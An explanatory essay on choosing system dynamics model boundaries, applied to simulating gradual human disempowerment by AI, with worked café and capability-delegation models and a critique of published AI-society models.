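# Choosing what a system dynamics model of AI's effects on society explains and what it takes as given

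## Background: model boundaries and the claim of gradual disempowerment

System dynamics is a method for simulating stocks, the flows that change them and the feedback loops between them, usually with differential equations. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, founded it in the late 1950s to study companies, and later applied it to cities and the whole world. A modeller can also use it to study how AI will affect a society, but she must first decide which relevant quantities the model will compute, which she will supply from outside and which she will leave out. These choices define the model boundary.

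Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work and decisions that gave people that influence. This loss might reinforce itself, or it might be driven only by outside causes. Which of the two a simulation shows depends largely on where the modeller set the model's boundary.

### Stocks, flows and loops

A café's regular customers form a stock, a quantity that builds up and runs down over time. Two flows change it, as people become regulars and regulars drift away. Regulars tell their friends about the café, and some of those friends become regulars and tell their own friends. This is a reinforcing loop, a closed chain of causes that amplifies a change in any of its variables. It amplifies decline as readily as growth, since fewer regulars bring fewer friends. But a fuller café also has longer queues, which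 drive people away. This is a balancing loop, which counteracts a change in any of its variables. Both loops act with a delay. Regulars put up with several bad mornings before they stop coming, so the café can keep filling for weeks after the queue has become too long for most people in it.

Stocks are harder to reason about than they look. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) showed 172 people at MIT's management school a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute. While 94 percent could tell when the most people entered, only 42 percent could tell when the store was fullest, which is where the two curves cross. Many people seem to expect a stock to follow its inflow. Sterman reports that most also believed that stabilizing carbon dioxide emissions would stabilize the climate. Emissions at the time were about double the rate of natural removal, so the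 stock in the air would have kept rising.

### Endogenous, exogenous and excluded variables

An endogenous variable is one whose value the model computes from its other variables. An exogenous variable affects the model but the model does not affect it; it can be a constant, a fixed trend or a scenario setting. An excluded variable does not appear in the model at all. Modellers list all three in a boundary chart, which for the café might look like this:

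| Endogenous | Exogenous | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | People walking down the street | A rival café |
| Length of the queue | Number of staff | Incomes in the neighbourhood |
| Recommendations to friends | Price of coffee | Working from home |

The chart's third column, which lists what the model excludes, could go on for ever. In *Exploring Feedback and Endogeneity in Agent-Based Models*, Martinez-Moyano and Macal (2013) advise modellers to list only the omissions that bear on the behaviour under study. Their example is a toy population model that computes population and births, takes deaths and fertility as given and has no mortality rate. The chart lists mortality as excluded, so a reader can see where the theory stops and what to add next. Omissions can also cause harm outside the model. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran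 and colleagues (2020) discuss software that scores defendants before trial, and warn that a design that ignores how judges, defendants and their families make decisions will lead to unfair outcomes.

Whether a variable is exogenous depends on the model. Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, call a variable exogenous when something outside the system sets its value, and add that it may become endogenous once the modeller describes a larger system. A modeller can take footfall as given for one café but not for the whole street, because a popular café draws people to the street. Druzdzel and Simon give the weather as an example of an outside influence in a model of crop yields. Sterman uses the weather to argue that almost nothing is exogenous. He notes that people warm the climate, and cites data from the eastern United States in which traffic and factory fumes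 build up over the working week and the chance of rain peaks at the weekend. These views are compatible, because a farmer planning next year's wheat can take the weather as given, but somebody modelling a century of industry cannot.

In system dynamics diagrams, a flow that enters or leaves the model begins or ends in a small cloud. The cloud marks the model's boundary and stands for a source or sink with no limit, so what happens there never affects the stock. If the café's new customers come out of a cloud, the modeller has assumed that the town can never run short of coffee drinkers. Sterman passes on advice from the late Barry Richmond, a fellow system dynamics modeller, to "challenge the clouds" by asking whether each one really is unlimited.

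Sterman's own challenge to DICE, William Nordhaus's influential model of climate and economy from the early 1990s, shows how a model's boundary can affect its conclusions. In DICE, 36 percent of emissions never enter the atmosphere, and carbon that leaves the atmosphere goes permanently into sinks of infinite capacity, whereas real oceans and forests fill up. Sterman reports that even a basic correction raises the warming caused by a given rate of emissions, and so weakens Nordhaus's conclusion that the best carbon tax is low.

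In a system dynamics diagram, the cloud symbols are about the only sign of the model's boundary. Naderi, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Anthropocene Systems-of-Systems*, complain that these diagrams have no line around the system, so an outside input, such as water from a neighbouring river basin, looks the same as a quantity inside it. They are recommending a rival notation, but the complaint is fair, and adding a boundary chart addresses most of it with little extra work.

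### Why the tradition looks for causes inside

Forrester wrote in 1968 that a model's boundary must contain every action essential to the behaviour under study. He called such a boundary closed, by which he meant causally closed. People and materials may cross it through the clouds that mark sources and sinks, but no outside force may produce the behaviour the model is meant to explain. Richardson, in *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking*, calls this the endogenous point of view and treats it as the foundation of the rest of the method, including feedback loops. If no cause may come from outside the boundary, the chains of cause and effect inside it must form loops.

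Richardson shows the practical reason for the rule with URBAN1, a 21-equation simplification of Forrester's city model. The simulated city grows, stagnates and starts to decay. At time 40, a jobs programme lets every business hire 30 percent more people. Unemployment drops at once, which makes the city more attractive. People move in, and unemployment climbs back to the level it would have reached without the programme. Richardson then supposes that the modeller had replaced the city's population with a careful statistical projection. The run without the programme could look the same as before. But the projected population doesn't change in response to the new jobs, so nobody moves in and the programme looks like a lasting success. Comparing the original run with the historical record would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake affects the results only when somebody changes a policy.

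One objection to the endogenous view is that some forces come from outside the system. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit appear to have driven long swings in its temperature, and no feedback loop through human society explains those. Richardson accepts this. He compares the analyst's view with the true state of affairs in a grid, and in one cell the analyst looks for internal causes of an external event and fails to find them. He still recommends the endogenous view in all circumstances because, he says, it is potentially empowering and "feels good to us".

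That is a weak reason. Richardson goes further and says that a study which does not look for internal causes is not really system dynamics, so a modeller trained in the tradition expects to find feedback loops. This expectation is useful when a company blames its falling sales on the market, but it is risky when studying gradual disempowerment, because people dispute whether the loss of influence comes from inside the system. A modeller who makes everything endogenous on principle has partly assumed the answer, and so has one who treats AI progress as a fixed curve because the curve was easy to get.

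### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the claim. It contrasts this claim with the more familiar scenario in AI safety, in which an AI system abruptly seizes control. The paper argues that people keep large institutions roughly on their side through explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice. They also have an implicit control, because institutions cannot run without human participation and so have to take some account of what people want. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of control, and this can happen without any AI system planning it.

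Firms need people's work and spending, and wages pay for much of that spending, so human preferences influence what the economy produces. If AI does the work more cheaply, those preferences have less influence. People have so far made stories and ideas and passed them on. As AI does more of this, ideas can spread without serving the people who hold them. States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and staffs its offices with software has less reason to listen to voters.

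Kulveit and colleagues also trace how each of the three systems influences the other two. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives. Cultural shifts change what people buy and how they vote. States regulate the economy and shape culture, for instance through schooling. A modeller would draw this as three stocks of human influence joined by six arrows. The arrows form five loops, of which three each link a pair of systems and two pass through all three systems in opposite directions. If a loss of human influence in one system causes further losses in the other two, all five loops are reinforcing. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy may only move the problem to another system. When a state taxes and regulates an economy that people no longer influence, more depends on whether people still influence the state.

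Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk, meaning that the harm arises from how many actors and institutions interact, not from any single system or decision. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear.

This argument is verbal and does not estimate the strength of the causal links. In *Position*, the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that the distortions "may be mutually reinforcing" and could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of influence. These are separate claims, because a self-reinforcing change can still be reversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to the premise of uninterrupted technical progress in gradual scenarios, which leaves little room for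 public resistance.

### Three verdicts and how to tell them apart

A modeller can classify a simulated loss of influence in three ways. The loss is externally driven if it settles once the exogenous inputs are held constant. It is self-reinforcing if a reinforcing loop inside the model keeps it going while those inputs stay constant. It is triggered and self-sustaining if an exogenous input starts it and it persists after that input has returned to its old value. To tell these cases apart, the modeller needs two extra runs, one that holds every input at its value on a chosen date from then on, and one that returns the inputs to their starting values.

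Suppose that each month 20 passers-by become regulars at the café and a tenth of the regulars stop coming. The stock of regulars settles at 200, where 20 people join and 20 leave. The owner then hands out leaflets, which raise arrivals to 40 a month.

If nobody recommends the café, the stock climbs to 400 and stays there while the leaflets continue. When they stop, it falls back to 200, so the growth was externally driven.

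If every hundred regulars now bring in 12 friends a month and ten leave, the stock's growth is self-reinforcing. It continues with the number of leaflets held constant at any level, even zero, until the queue drives enough people away.

Finally, suppose that people recommend the café only when it looks lively, say when it has at least 350 regulars, and that every hundred regulars then bring in five friends a month. Without leaflets, the stock again settles at 200. With them, it passes 350 in the fourteenth month, and the owner can then stop handing them out. The stock will still settle at 400, where 20 passers-by and 20 friends replace the 40 regulars who leave each month. The café then has twice its old clientele, although the input is back at its old value. If she had stopped after a year, at about 340 regulars, the stock would have fallen back to 200. Only removing the leaflets shows that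 they triggered a self-sustaining change. Freezing the inputs would not show this, because the stock also settles, at 800, if the leaflets continue indefinitely.

A reinforcing loop in the diagram does not settle whether growth comes from inside the model either. If every hundred regulars bring in five friends a month whatever the size of the café, the leaflets raise the number of regulars from 400 to 800, and it returns to 400 when the leafleting stops. The loop doubles the effect of the leaflets, but the growth is still externally driven. Martinez-Moyano and Macal distinguish structural endogeneity, a variable's place in the loops, from behavioural endogeneity, the extent to which those loops move it. A variable can be part of every loop in a model and still do little more than follow an outside input. The five loops that can be drawn from Kulveit and colleagues therefore show that disempowerment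 could be internally driven, but whether it is depends on the strength of the causal links.

Delays can make this test misleading. In the café without recommendations, the number of regulars *t* months after the leaflets begin is 400 − 200e^(−t/10), which gives about 326 after ten months and 390 after thirty. The number is still rising after two and a half years, although the owner has changed nothing since the leaflets began and there is no reinforcing loop. A modeller who stopped the simulation too early could mistake this growth for self-reinforcing growth. The remedy is to run the simulation for several times its longest delay. Here the delay is ten months, and 5 percent of the gap remains after thirty. The shape of the curve also helps, because a driven variable usually slows as it nears equilibrium, while a strong reinforcing loop speeds it up. But with several delays in a row, even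 a driven variable can speed up at first, so a long simulation is a safer check than the shape of the curve.

A stock with no outflow is a worse case. If the café never lost a customer, its clientele would grow for as long as anyone walked in, and it would keep everyone the leaflets had ever brought. The clientele would seem to pass both runs just because it accumulates customers, even with no feedback loop. Before testing such a stock, the modeller should ask what reduces it in the real world and add that outflow to the model.

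## How the boundary decides the answer: a small model worked through

The café examples were about how to classify growth inside a model whose boundary was already settled. A model with two variables is enough to show that moving the boundary can change the classification without changing any simulated number.

The two variables are AI capability, K, and delegation, D, the share of tasks that people hand to AI systems. K is an index on the same scale as D, so a K of 0.2 means that people would hand over a fifth of all tasks if they had fully adjusted to what AI can do. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration. The model covers only an early phase, when delegation is too small to reach any limit, and deliberately leaves limits out. Forrester did something similar in 1968, as Richardson recounts, when he gave the failing company in his model an infinite market so that nobody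 could blame its falling sales on a shortage of customers. Because K and D have no ceiling, any slowdown in the runs below must come from the links between them.

People take time to notice what AI can do, try it out and reorganize their work. Delegation therefore follows capability with a delay:

dD/dt = (K − D)/T, with T = 2 years

If K stays constant, D closes 63 percent of the gap in two years and 95 percent in six. The versions below differ mainly in what determines K.

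### Version A: capability comes from outside

In version A, capability is exogenous. K rises by 0.03 a year, however much people delegate. After a few years D also rises by 0.03 a year and stays 0.06 behind K, because D rises by half the gap each year and half of 0.06 is 0.03.

Suppose the modeller freezes K at 0.30 when D is 0.24. D climbs to 0.30 and stops. Its growth was externally driven, and only the backlog of 0.03 × T was left to clear. A longer delay makes the backlog larger (0.15 if T is five years), but the growth is still externally driven.

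D is endogenous, but it belongs to no loop and only follows K with a lag. Food spending is similar in a model described by Martinez-Moyano and Macal, which computes it by multiplying three assumed numbers. A boundary chart for version A would list delegation as endogenous, and a reader could easily think the model explains more than it does.

### Version B: delegation pays for capability

AI companies earn money from the tasks people hand over, and can spend it on better systems. Version B adds this link:

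dK/dt = rD, with r = 0.3 a year

When D is 0.1, K rises by 0.03 a year, as it did in version A. But now the rise in K leads to more delegation, which makes K rise faster. This is a reinforcing loop, and the model's only remaining exogenous inputs are the constants r and T.

To find how fast the loop grows, suppose that K and D both grow at the same constant rate x, so that K = ke^(xt) and D = de^(xt). The equation for capability then gives xk = rd, and the equation for delegation gives xd = (k − d)/T. Replacing k in the second equation with rd/x and tidying up leaves

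x² + x/T − r/T = 0

With r = 0.3 and T = 2, the solutions are 0.211 and −0.711. The negative one belongs to a part of the motion that fades within a few years. The positive one remains, so capability and delegation both grow at 21.1 percent a year and double every 3.3 years with no outside push. (This is a continuous rate, which compounds to 23.5 percent over a full year.)

The delay slows this growth but cannot stop it, because for any positive r the equation has one positive solution, however long the delay. If people adjusted at once, the rate would be 30 percent; if T were four years, it would be 17.6 percent.

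At this rate, K would grow from 0.05 to 1, which stands for every task, in about 14 years. The growth would have to slow well before then. Epidemic models have the same weakness. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* notes that sustained exponential growth is not often observed, probably because people and governments respond as conditions get worse.

### Both versions fit the same history

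An exogenous series can have any shape, so the modeller can replace the straight line in version A with historical data. Suppose K grew at 21.1 percent a year in those data. D then grows at the same rate, and the delegation equation fixes its level at K/(1 + 0.211 × 2), or 0.703K. Version B has the same delegation equation and growth rate, so D is 0.703K there too. The two versions give identical values of K and D on every date, so no statistical test on this history could distinguish between them.

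The two versions still differ on what drives the growth in delegation. If the modeller freezes K in version A, delegation rises by another 42 percent, from 0.703K to K, and stops, so its growth was externally driven. Version B has no outside trend to freeze, and its growth continues and is self-reinforcing. Holding K fixed in version B would also make D settle, but K isn't an input there, so this would remove the feedback loop instead of testing it.

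A mix of the two structures could also produce the same history. For example, an outside inflow could supply half the growth in K and delegation the other half, with r at 0.15. Any other split would fit too. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) has a mixed structure, in which a model's capability belongs to a loop with human cognitive capacity and data quality while innovation enters from outside. In the half-and-half version, freezing the outside inflow slows growth to 12.1 percent a year in the long run but doesn't end it, so the growth is self-reinforcing even though half of it used to come from outside.

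Economists call theories that fit the same data observationally equivalent, as in Sargent's *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975). For linear models like this one, an exact condition determines when this happens. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus ask when a single observed path is enough to recover a model's equations in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025). On a graph of D against K, the shared history is a straight line through the origin. In both versions, this line is an invariant subspace, a smaller region of the possible states that a run starting inside it cannot leave by itself. Casolo and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that a path inside an invariant subspace cannot identify the system, because another system can agree with it there and differ everywhere else. *Identifiability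 Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021) turns the same condition into a score, which for most systems is zero exactly when the path cannot identify the system.

Version B moves towards the line from wherever it starts, so it gets close even though, as Casolo and colleagues point out, a starting state picked at random will almost never lie exactly in such a subspace. Relative to the size of K and D, its distance from the line halves about every nine months, and about 1 percent is left after five years. Casolo and colleagues also prove that the closer a path starts to the line, the longer rival systems remain hard to tell apart. Steady growth is therefore close to the least informative history a modeller could have.

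Software that learns equations from data doesn't solve the problem. Casolo and colleagues tried two widely used methods and kept only the results that reproduced the observed path well. These results generally contained more mistakes about which links existed when the true system had fewer links. That is worrying for anyone choosing a boundary, since the choice is largely about which links exist.

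Researchers have mistaken an outside push for a loop. *Medical Innovation*, by Coleman, Katz and Menzel, followed the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors and became a standard case of social contagion, in which doctors take up a drug because their colleagues have. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) argue that this study and several later ones mixed up contagion with the drug's aggressive marketing. When they used newly collected advertising data to control for marketing, the contagion effects disappeared. But the answer differs from one drug to another. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* finds contagion among physicians in Manhattan even after controlling for time, individual salespeople and other marketing. It puts the social multiplier of marketing, the extra effect through contagion, at about 11 percent,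 so the loop there adds only modestly to the outside push.

Both studies could separate the two causes because they had data on the outside push, which didn't simply move in step with adoption. In the history that versions A and B share, K and D always move in step. The same kind of regularity explains why the Bass model, a standard model of how new products spread, describes sales well although it contains neither price nor advertising. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, added both and showed that the larger model contains the original as a special case. In the formula that *The Bass Model* reproduces, price and advertising enter as percentage changes. A price that falls by the same percentage every year therefore multiplies the rate of adoption by a constant. The original model's parameters can absorb that constant, so a modeller looking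 only at the sales curve could not tell that the price had mattered.

### An intervention separates them

Casolo and colleagues note that a researcher who can start a system from different states can always identify it. Nobody can restart a society from a different state, but a policy can push it off its usual path.

Suppose a new law halves the delegation people seek at every level of capability. The delegation equation becomes dD/dt = (K/2 − D)/T. In version A, the law does not affect capability. Delegation drops to half of what it would have been, and then both variables grow at 21.1 percent a year as before. In version B, less delegation funds less capability. The last term of the growth equation halves, so growth falls to 12.1 percent a year and the doubling time becomes 5.7 years. Ten years after the law, delegation has roughly quadrupled in version A but only doubled in version B.

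A government would get quite different advice from the two versions. In version A, a law that halves delegation delays it by one doubling time, so delegation reaches each later level 3.3 years later than it would have without the law. In version B, the law also slows subsequent growth, so the delay keeps getting longer. A modeller who uses version A when the real world works like version B will underestimate the law's effect, and one who makes the opposite mistake will predict a lasting slowdown that doesn't happen.

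The evidence from such a law would also come slowly. After one year, delegation is about 8 percent below its old level in both versions. Capability is a better measure to watch, but it is only 3 percent lower in version B than in version A after one year, and 15 percent lower after three.

Forrester made a related complaint in 1982 about world models that took population as given. According to Richardson, he expected researchers to study population more once it was back inside the models. The boundary can thus affect which remedies people look for and how well those remedies appear to work. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) warns that treating advanced AI mainly as an outside threat risks misdiagnosing the problem. It accepts, though, that AI can look like an outside shock to a single state or market and still come from inside civilization as a whole.

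### Policy that responds to delegation

So far the model has no government that reacts to events. Suppose that the state restrains investment in AI more heavily as delegation spreads, for instance by taxing AI revenue or tightening its licensing rules:

dK/dt = (r − q)D

Delegation now affects capability in two ways. It funds more capability through r, as part of a reinforcing loop. When q is positive, it also leads to restraint, as part of a balancing loop.

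With q at 0.2, the balancing loop slows growth to 8.5 percent a year but is too weak to stop it. At 0.3, the two links cancel, so capability stays constant and delegation catches up with it. At 0.4, both solutions of the growth equation are negative (−0.138 and −0.362), so in the long run K and D halve every five years.

Even this last policy would look like a failure at first. If the state adopts it while K and D are on their usual growth path, delegation rises another 19 percent over two years, because people are still catching up with what AI could already do. Delegation takes more than five years to return to its starting level.

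Capability in this sense (K) can fall if companies withdraw systems or can no longer afford to run them, but people will not forget how to build them. If K could never fall, any q above 0.3 would stop the growth without reversing it, and delegation would settle at K.

Policy can also speed up growth. An industry that gets rich from delegation may use its money to win subsidies and looser rules, which makes q negative. With q at −0.1, growth rises to 26.2 percent a year and the doubling time falls to 2.6 years. The diagram is the same as before except for the sign of the policy arrow.

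The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rare test of how much one balancing link can improve a real model's forecasts. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) built a simple epidemic model in which transmission falls as people perceive a higher risk of death and recovers as the risk recedes. They used it to forecast weekly deaths in 53 American states and territories, up to 20 weeks ahead, from 46 starting dates. It beat the median forecast of a set of 61 established models and the variants of their own model. Without the behavioural link, it did significantly worse than the median, and worse than most of the individual models. The omission was common; *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* found that only one of the models forecasting deaths explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic worsened.

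Rahmandad and colleagues also found that many models did worse than a naive forecast in which deaths stay at their latest level. They attribute this to the same balancing loop. People take more care when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, so on average each infected person infects about one other and deaths change slowly. A forecast that assumes a constant can therefore do well because of a loop it leaves out.

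This is good evidence that a missing balancing link can ruin a forecast, but it gives less reason to hope that data on AI will reveal the right boundary. Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the fact and admit that hindsight probably helped. They also think reliable comparisons between models need thousands of data points. The pandemic supplied that many, over several waves in dozens of places, but a period of steady AI growth has no waves.

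### The versions side by side

The growth rates below are those that each version reaches in the long run.

| Version | What changes K | Growth of D | Doubling time | With outside inputs frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, straight line | Outside trend | 0.03 a year | Not constant | D rises by 0.06 and stops: externally driven |
| A, exponential | Outside trend | 21.1% a year | 3.3 years | D rises by 42% and stops: externally driven |
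| A, exponential, half the delegation sought | Outside trend | 21.1% a year | 3.3 years | D rises by 42% and stops: externally driven |
| Half and half | Outside inflow + 0.15D | 21.1% a year | 3.3 years | Growth slows to 12.1%: self-reinforcing |
| B | 0.3D | 21.1% a year | 3.3 years | Growth continues: self-reinforcing |
| B, half the delegation sought | 0.3D | 12.1% a year | 5.7 years | Growth continues: self-reinforcing |
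| B, weak policy (q = 0.2) | 0.1D | 8.5% a year | 8.1 years | Growth continues: self-reinforcing |
| B, matching policy (q = 0.3) | Nothing | None | None | D catches up with K and stops |
| B, strong policy (q = 0.4) | −0.1D | Dies out (rates −0.138 and −0.362) | None | K and D decline |
| B, captured policy (q = −0.1) | 0.4D | 26.2% a year | 2.6 years | Growth continues: self-reinforcing |

Versions A and B differ by one arrow, from delegation to capability, which turns an externally driven change into a self-reinforcing one. As long as nothing opposes this link, its strength affects only the speed of growth, whereas the strength of a balancing link determines whether growth continues at all. Delegation doubles every eight years under the weak policy and dies out under the strong one, even though both have the same diagram. So a modeller who argues that society will correct itself has to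 estimate the strength of the balancing loop as well as show that it exists.

The model is not evidence that any real society has these links, or has them at these strengths. The r of 0.3 was chosen for convenience and does not estimate how much capability the revenue from AI pays for. The model is also linear, so it has no threshold like the café's 350 regulars, and in version B any capability above zero starts the growth. Most importantly, delegation is not the same as disempowerment, because people can hand over a task and still decide what it is for, check the result and take it back. To represent human influence, the model would need a third variable and an arrow from delegation to it. Whether influence then affects delegation in return is another choice of boundary.

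## Writing the boundary down: procedure and an audit of published models

One arrow changed the verdict in the two-variable model without changing its simulated history. So readers can't judge a larger model's verdict from its results alone. They also need to know which arrows the modeller considered, which she left out, and why.

### Five steps

1. State the question and the time horizon.
2. List the variables that might matter.
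3. Ask of each one whether the outcome could change it within the horizon, and if so how strongly and how fast.
4. Classify it as endogenous, exogenous or excluded.
5. Write down the reason.

Suppose a modeller wants to know whether people in a medium-sized country will lose influence over their government in the next 20 years as they hand work to AI, and whether the loss would continue if AI stopped improving. To answer the second part, she must run the model with AI capability held constant. She can ignore processes that take longer than 20 years.

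Published models cover widely different time horizons. *Modeling and Analysis of the Impacts of the Rise in AI Use* (Laddha, Ogueda and Seshaiyer, 2025) simulates 365 days, while *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017) forecasts to 2100. A modeller can reasonably hold the tax code fixed for a year, but not until 2100.

She can list the variables by working backwards from the outcome, asking what would raise or lower people's influence and then what would change those things. Asking people who expect a different answer also helps, because they will name loops she doesn't believe in.

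The third step takes the most work, partly because it covers indirect routes as well as direct ones. In the case of AI capability, if the country supplies 2 percent of AI companies' revenue, its effect on capability is probably small. In the two-variable model, delegation raised capability at a rate of 0.3 a year worldwide, so this country's share of that link is 0.006. With 0.006 in the same growth equation, delegation grows by 0.6 percent a year. On its own, the loop would take 117 years to double delegation and would add about 13 percent in 20 years, so she can leave it out and treat capability as exogenous. But if the country were the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, an export ban could slow AI everywhere, and the country's share of revenue would be the wrong measure of its influence.

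A model can leave out a strong link if its effects arrive too slowly to matter within the simulated period. For example, if people who lose influence also have fewer children, the workforce will eventually shrink, but a child born today will hardly have started work when the simulation ends. A 60-year model might need to include the same link.

The modeller's record might then look like this:

| Variable | Could the outcome change it within 20 years? | Class | Reason |
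|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | It is part of the outcome | Endogenous | The model has to explain it |
| Human influence over the state | It is part of the outcome | Endogenous | The model has to explain it |
| AI capability | Barely, through 2 percent of revenue | Exogenous | Reconsider if the country controls a vital supply |
| State policy | Yes, within an election or two | Endogenous | Voters and AI companies can both change it |
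| Public opinion | Yes, possibly within months | Endogenous | People react to lost jobs and bad decisions |
| Working-age population | Hardly, because births act too slowly | Exogenous | The statistics office publishes projections |
| War | Perhaps | Excluded | It could change everything, but nobody can write a credible equation for it |

The last column makes this more useful than a plain boundary chart, because a critic who thinks the country's share of AI revenue is 20 percent can see which classification that figure would change.

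Often nobody knows the answer in the third step. The modeller should not treat this as a no. She can build the model both ways, which takes one extra equation in the two-variable case, and report both conclusions.

### An inclusion rule and its side effect

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, developed a stricter rule in 2026 while modelling how governments might limit AI. The team included a variable only if it helped complete a feedback loop from a written causal story. Each story had to concern limits on AI capability and be supported by research.

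The team could have expanded any variable into its own model, so it set three conditions for expanding one. The variable had to be important to the whole system's behaviour, its current output had to differ from known real-world patterns, and modelling it correctly had to require new inputs. When the team could not see how to expand an important variable, it took this as a sign of a possible research question.

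These rules came out of some wasted effort. At first the team went straight to the simulation software and built detailed subsystems that it struggled to connect. It made progress after its members wrote out their causal stories in plain English. One group checked the stories against the literature while another drew the connections between them. Scope creep was still a constant problem, and the team came to see the choice of scope as part of the research. It used guiding principles instead of fixing a boundary at the outset.

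The three conditions for expansion seem a good way to limit a model's growth, since a variable has to meet all of them. The second is hard to apply to the future, though, because there are no real-world patterns for how a state treats its citizens once AI does most of the work. A variable for this could never qualify.

A more serious side effect of the inclusion rule is that it favours feedback over outside causes. Falling chip prices or a rival country's progress can drive a system without completing any loop in it, so the rule allows them only as settings. A model built this way will be full of feedback because variables had to complete a loop to be included. That suits the team's purpose of tracing how harm from AI might turn into regulation, but it doesn't suit someone asking whether disempowerment reinforces itself. For that question, a modeller could use a wider rule that admits a variable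 if it completes a loop or could produce the behaviour from outside.

### How wide to draw it

Leaving an arrow out of a model amounts to setting its strength to zero. This is the main argument for a wide boundary, because nobody will question an assumption that isn't shown in the diagram. The AI Safety Camp team reports that unexamined assumptions became visible and uncomfortable once it had to make them precise enough to calculate with.

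The argument for a narrow boundary is that it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. Three variables allow six arrows between them, ten allow 90 and twenty allow 380, and most of the links in a model of AI and society have no measured strength. Moosavihaghighi (2025), in *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, changes twelve existing parameters for a single policy scenario. One is the level of social dissatisfaction at which protests force a change of policy, which he raises from 10 to 12, although either value would be hard to confirm with a survey.

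Checking a model also gets harder quickly as constants are added. Version B of the two-variable model has two, so testing every combination of a low, middle and high value for each takes nine runs. With twelve constants, it takes 531,441. A computer can do that many runs, but a person still has to judge which results are believable.

In *Analyzing the Impacts of AI Development and Adaptation on Human Life* (2024), Moosavihaghighi set out to simulate the effects of AI on human life in general, and promised to show only their broad dimensions. In his 2025 paper, he narrowed the subject to unemployment and inequality in the United States, and said he did so because of complexity.

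Assumptions can stay hidden from readers even when a model has a wide boundary. The AI Safety Camp model grew so complex, despite its rules, that the team moved some of its logic into hidden code, put related variables in folders and offered users only a selection of the settings. These are sensible ways to make a diagram readable, but readers again have to trust what they can't see.

For a question about disempowerment, it is probably better to start with a small model and add arrows that could change the result. The modeller adds one arrow at a time, repeats the run with frozen inputs, and keeps the arrow if the classification changes or the loss becomes much larger. Few arrows will matter as much as the behavioural link did in Rahmandad and colleagues' epidemic model, and the modeller can list those that change little as excluded.

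### AI investment inside the loops

Moosavihaghighi's model covers the United States from 2000 to 2035. It has six reinforcing and five balancing loops, and AI investment belongs to several of them. In one reinforcing loop, investment raises productivity, which gives firms a competitive advantage and more profit to invest. In another, automation puts people out of work and holds down wages, so wealth builds up among owners, who invest it in more AI. In a balancing loop that works against these, unemployed people spend less, so firms earn less and AI investment falls.

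Policy and public opinion are in the loops too. Inequality and unemployment make people dissatisfied, which puts pressure on politicians to introduce reforms. Wealth also buys political influence, which produces policies that favour the wealthy.

The paper defines the model's boundaries by time, place and subject, but it does not list which variables are exogenous. A reader has to work this out from the scenarios, where the modeller's settings determine much of the outcome. The Gini coefficient in the table below measures income inequality from 0, where everybody has the same income, to 1, where one person has all the income.

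| Run | What the modeller sets | AI investment in 2035 | Unemployment in 2035 | Gini in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trend, no new policy | $152 billion | 5.2% | 0.49 |
| 1-A | DeepSeek arrives and US firms invest more | Over $200 billion | 6.5% | 0.52 |
| 1-B | DeepSeek arrives and US firms invest less | About $140 billion | 4.8% | 0.46 |
| 2 | AI tax, retraining and regulation | $152 billion | 4.5% | 0.44 |
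| 3 | Hiring quotas, an AI dividend and other measures | $152 billion | 4.3% | 0.42 |

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer whose low-cost models compete with American ones. The model covers only the United States, so DeepSeek's arrival has to be an external input. Less obviously, the American firms' response is also an input, chosen by the modeller. The paper's abstract attributes the 6.5 percent unemployment to DeepSeek's expansion, but the same expansion lowers unemployment below the base run if those firms respond by cutting their own research. Loops linking competition to investment could in principle have computed the response.

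The policy scenarios have a similar weakness. In scenario 2, Moosavihaghighi lowers the growth rate of AI investment from 0.065 to 0.055 because a tax would discourage reinvestment, and lowers the sensitivity of jobs to automation from 0.018 to 0.012 because retraining would help. The resulting fall in unemployment partly restates these two assumptions. The experiments therefore set state policy from outside the model, although the diagram shows it as a response to other variables.

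The paper prints no equations, and its figures don't show whether the rise in unemployment is self-reinforcing. AI investment grows from $3.8 billion in 2000 to $104 billion in 2024, or 14.8 percent a year. (The paper gives 105 percent, apparently by dividing the total growth by 25 years.) From 2024 to 2035 the rate is only 3.5 percent, not much above the 3 percent that the paper reports for past GDP growth. Something in the model slows this growth sharply. It could be a balancing loop, in which falling consumer demand holds back investment, or a ceiling that the modeller set from outside.

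Moosavihaghighi tested the model by doubling and halving AI investment and three other main variables. Doubling investment increases market concentration, while halving it slows innovation but spreads economic power more evenly. For some of the variables, job displacement rises whether they are doubled or halved, and he concludes that without retraining and other support, unemployment will rise slightly in any scenario. This is some evidence that investment is not the only thing raising unemployment. But a factor of two is small for a quantity that grew 27-fold in the historical data, and changing the size of a variable is a different test from holding the outside inputs constant.

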